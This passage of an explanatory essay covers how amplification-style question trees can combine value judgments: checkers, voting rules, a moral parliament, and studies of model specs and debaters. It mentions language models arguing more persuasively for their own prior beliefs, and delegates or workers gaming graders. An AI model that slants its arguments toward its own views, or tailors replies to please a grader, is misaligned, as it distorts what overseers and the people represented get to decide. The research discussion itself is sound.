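Participants can often say the same thing much more briefly. Suppose the city's money would prevent either 300 falls or 40 hospital stays for children with asthma. The root can cover every view of how these compare by saying that the falls programme is better unless preventing one hospital stay is worth more than preventing 7.5 falls. If ten value choices each add to or subtract from a programme's score without affecting one another, a participant needs only eleven numbers, a starting score and ten adjustments, to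 cover all 1,024 cases. If every pair of choices can also interact, the participant needs 56.

Ought's pointers let someone multiply 300 falls by "#1", the value of preventing a fall, without knowing what #1 is. Their work doesn't depend on the value, so the tree can reuse it for any value. This stops working when a value choice affects which questions to ask. If the city might care about injuries to carers, for example, someone has to find out how many there are. A choice that changes every question in a branch of 31 nodes could add another 31 nodes, which is manageable if such choices are rare.

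The root could also ask the city about its values first and work out only the case that applies. But participants may not discover which choices matter until they have done much of the work. Testing the answer by changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that matter. If the benefit counts as too small and the distribution as unfair under the starting assumptions, the answer changes from no to yes only if participants relax both assumptions.

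Conditions don't help with value choices nobody notices. A participant who regards their definition of a serious fall as common sense won't attach a condition to it. A participant who wants a particular outcome can mention the conditions the city will easily accept and leave out the controversial one. If each of ten choices independently has a 90 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that the city hears about all ten is 35 per cent.

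### Asking more than one person

If several participants answer the same question, comparing their answers can reveal choices that none of them would have reported. In theory, several informed people can reveal the whole truth about a question with more than one dimension. The practical problem is the size of the tree. If three people answer every question below the root and each asks five sub-questions of their own, the city tree grows to about 12.2 million nodes, 625 times its original size. If the three share one set of sub-questions, the tree only roughly triples, but none of them will notice if the person who wrote the set left out a question.

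Ought suggests checking a few contributions in depth and learning to predict the results of these checks from signals that are easier to obtain. Its proposal allows for workers with different motivations and abilities. In the city tree, a second participant could recount one in every hundred batches of ambulance calls, and anyone who often got the count wrong would lose pay. The method is much less useful for judgments about fairness. If Ann is asked what reward Ben's reply deserves, she may give it nothing because she disagrees with him, and the workers will learn to write what she likes.

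Disagreement can also show that the instructions are at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. They compared the responses of twelve models, then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. Three models judged the responses by majority vote, and one of these judges was also among the five being checked. All five failed the check in 0.7 per cent of cases where they disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of cases where they disagreed most. Some of these cases exposed direct contradictions in the rules. A developer could use the same method to test a manual before giving it to a tree.

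The judges disagreed with each other too. Any two of them reached the same verdict only about 70 per cent of the time, often because they read the rules differently. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response, all five models would have failed in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement cases instead of 9.7.

In a large tree, the rule for combining objections matters even more. Suppose three checkers read every reply in the city tree and each wrongly objects to one good reply in 100, independently of the others. They will stop about 580 good replies if one objection is enough to stop a reply, but only about six if two are required. But if only one of the three cares about the poorer districts, requiring two objections also means that she can't stop a reply when she alone objects.

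Checkers could also inspect the whole tree. Ought describes a command that lets participants examine the record of all the questions and answers. The city could ask which nodes discounted future benefits and at what rate, and find that one branch used 3 per cent and another used none. This should work well for anything people can search for by name. But Ought doubts that participants who each see only a small part of a long record can reason well about the whole, and a participant who doesn't recognise a value choice in a reply may not recognise it in the record either.

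### Majority voting and the moral parliament

When differences remain after people have examined them, the tree needs a rule for settling them. Suppose 60 per cent of the pool puts falls first and 40 per cent puts asthma first. If one randomly chosen person decides, falls will be chosen 60 per cent of the time. With a majority vote, that rises to 65 per cent for three people and about 98 per cent for 101. Larger panels give more consistent answers, but across thousands of nodes they leave the minority with almost no influence.

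Some methods of combining judgments could make this worse. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several language models' ratings of how acceptable an action is. It estimates how reliable each model is and weights its ratings accordingly, which makes sense if a model is answering almost at random. Repeating this throughout a tree would be risky where people hold different values. If a participant lost a tenth of their remaining weight every time the others outvoted them, however carefully they had thought, they would have 12 per cent of their original weight after 20 defeats.

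A moral parliament gives minorities votes to bargain with. Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2009, based on work with the philosopher Toby Ord, for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. In a city, each view could instead get delegates in proportion to how many residents hold it.

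Suppose supporters of one view hold 60 seats and supporters of another hold 40, and the two groups disagree about two decisions. The larger group gains 3 points for getting its way on the first decision and 1 for the second. The smaller group gains 1 and 3, respectively.

| How they decide | Larger view | Smaller view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each decision | 4 | 0 |
| Lottery on each, in proportion to seats | 2.4 | 1.6 |
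| Each gets its way on the decision it cares about more | 3 | 3 |

With ordinary voting, the side with more votes has no reason to make a deal. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide the result, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. Both sides then prefer the deal in the bottom row.

A tree makes such deals difficult because it separates the decisions that delegates would need to trade against each other. Participants who disagree about how to count falls in one district have nothing to offer each other, since they don't know what other nodes are deciding. A parliament therefore fits most naturally at the root, before the work is divided. Delegates could agree there on matters such as the discount rate and the weight for poorer districts, and put the results in the manual. They would still have a reason to exaggerate,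 because a delegate who pretends to care about a decision can demand something in return for giving way on it.

One model could play all the delegates. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for "virtual bargaining", in which a model lists the possible actions and everyone involved, then simulates a negotiation that aims to benefit them all. Any node could do this with little compute. But the model decides who is on the list, so if it leaves out carers, the negotiation won't represent them.

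A model may also argue better for some people's views than for others'. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured the prior beliefs of four language models on subjective questions, including moral dilemmas, and had them debate before a less capable model. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. A parliament whose delegates all come from one model might therefore favour that model's opinions, even if the seats are fairly divided. The city could reduce this risk by choosing delegates who hold the views they represent.

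The models in the nodes still have to learn whatever priorities a parliament or a vote produces. Buyl and colleagues examined this in ordinary training, where one model learns to predict people's choices and a second model trains on its scores. They ranked the 21 principles by how often each one won when it conflicted with another, and compared the models' rankings with people's. On one of the two collections, the two predicting models they trained ordered 14 and 21 per cent of pairs of principles differently from people. The two language models trained on those scores differed from people on 71 and 44 per cent of pairs, slightly more than before the training. A random order would differ on about half. These were small models, and the study measured their priorities by asking them to choose between replies, which may not show how they would write their own. But iterated amplification trains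 a new model in every round, so a developer would have to check its priorities each time.
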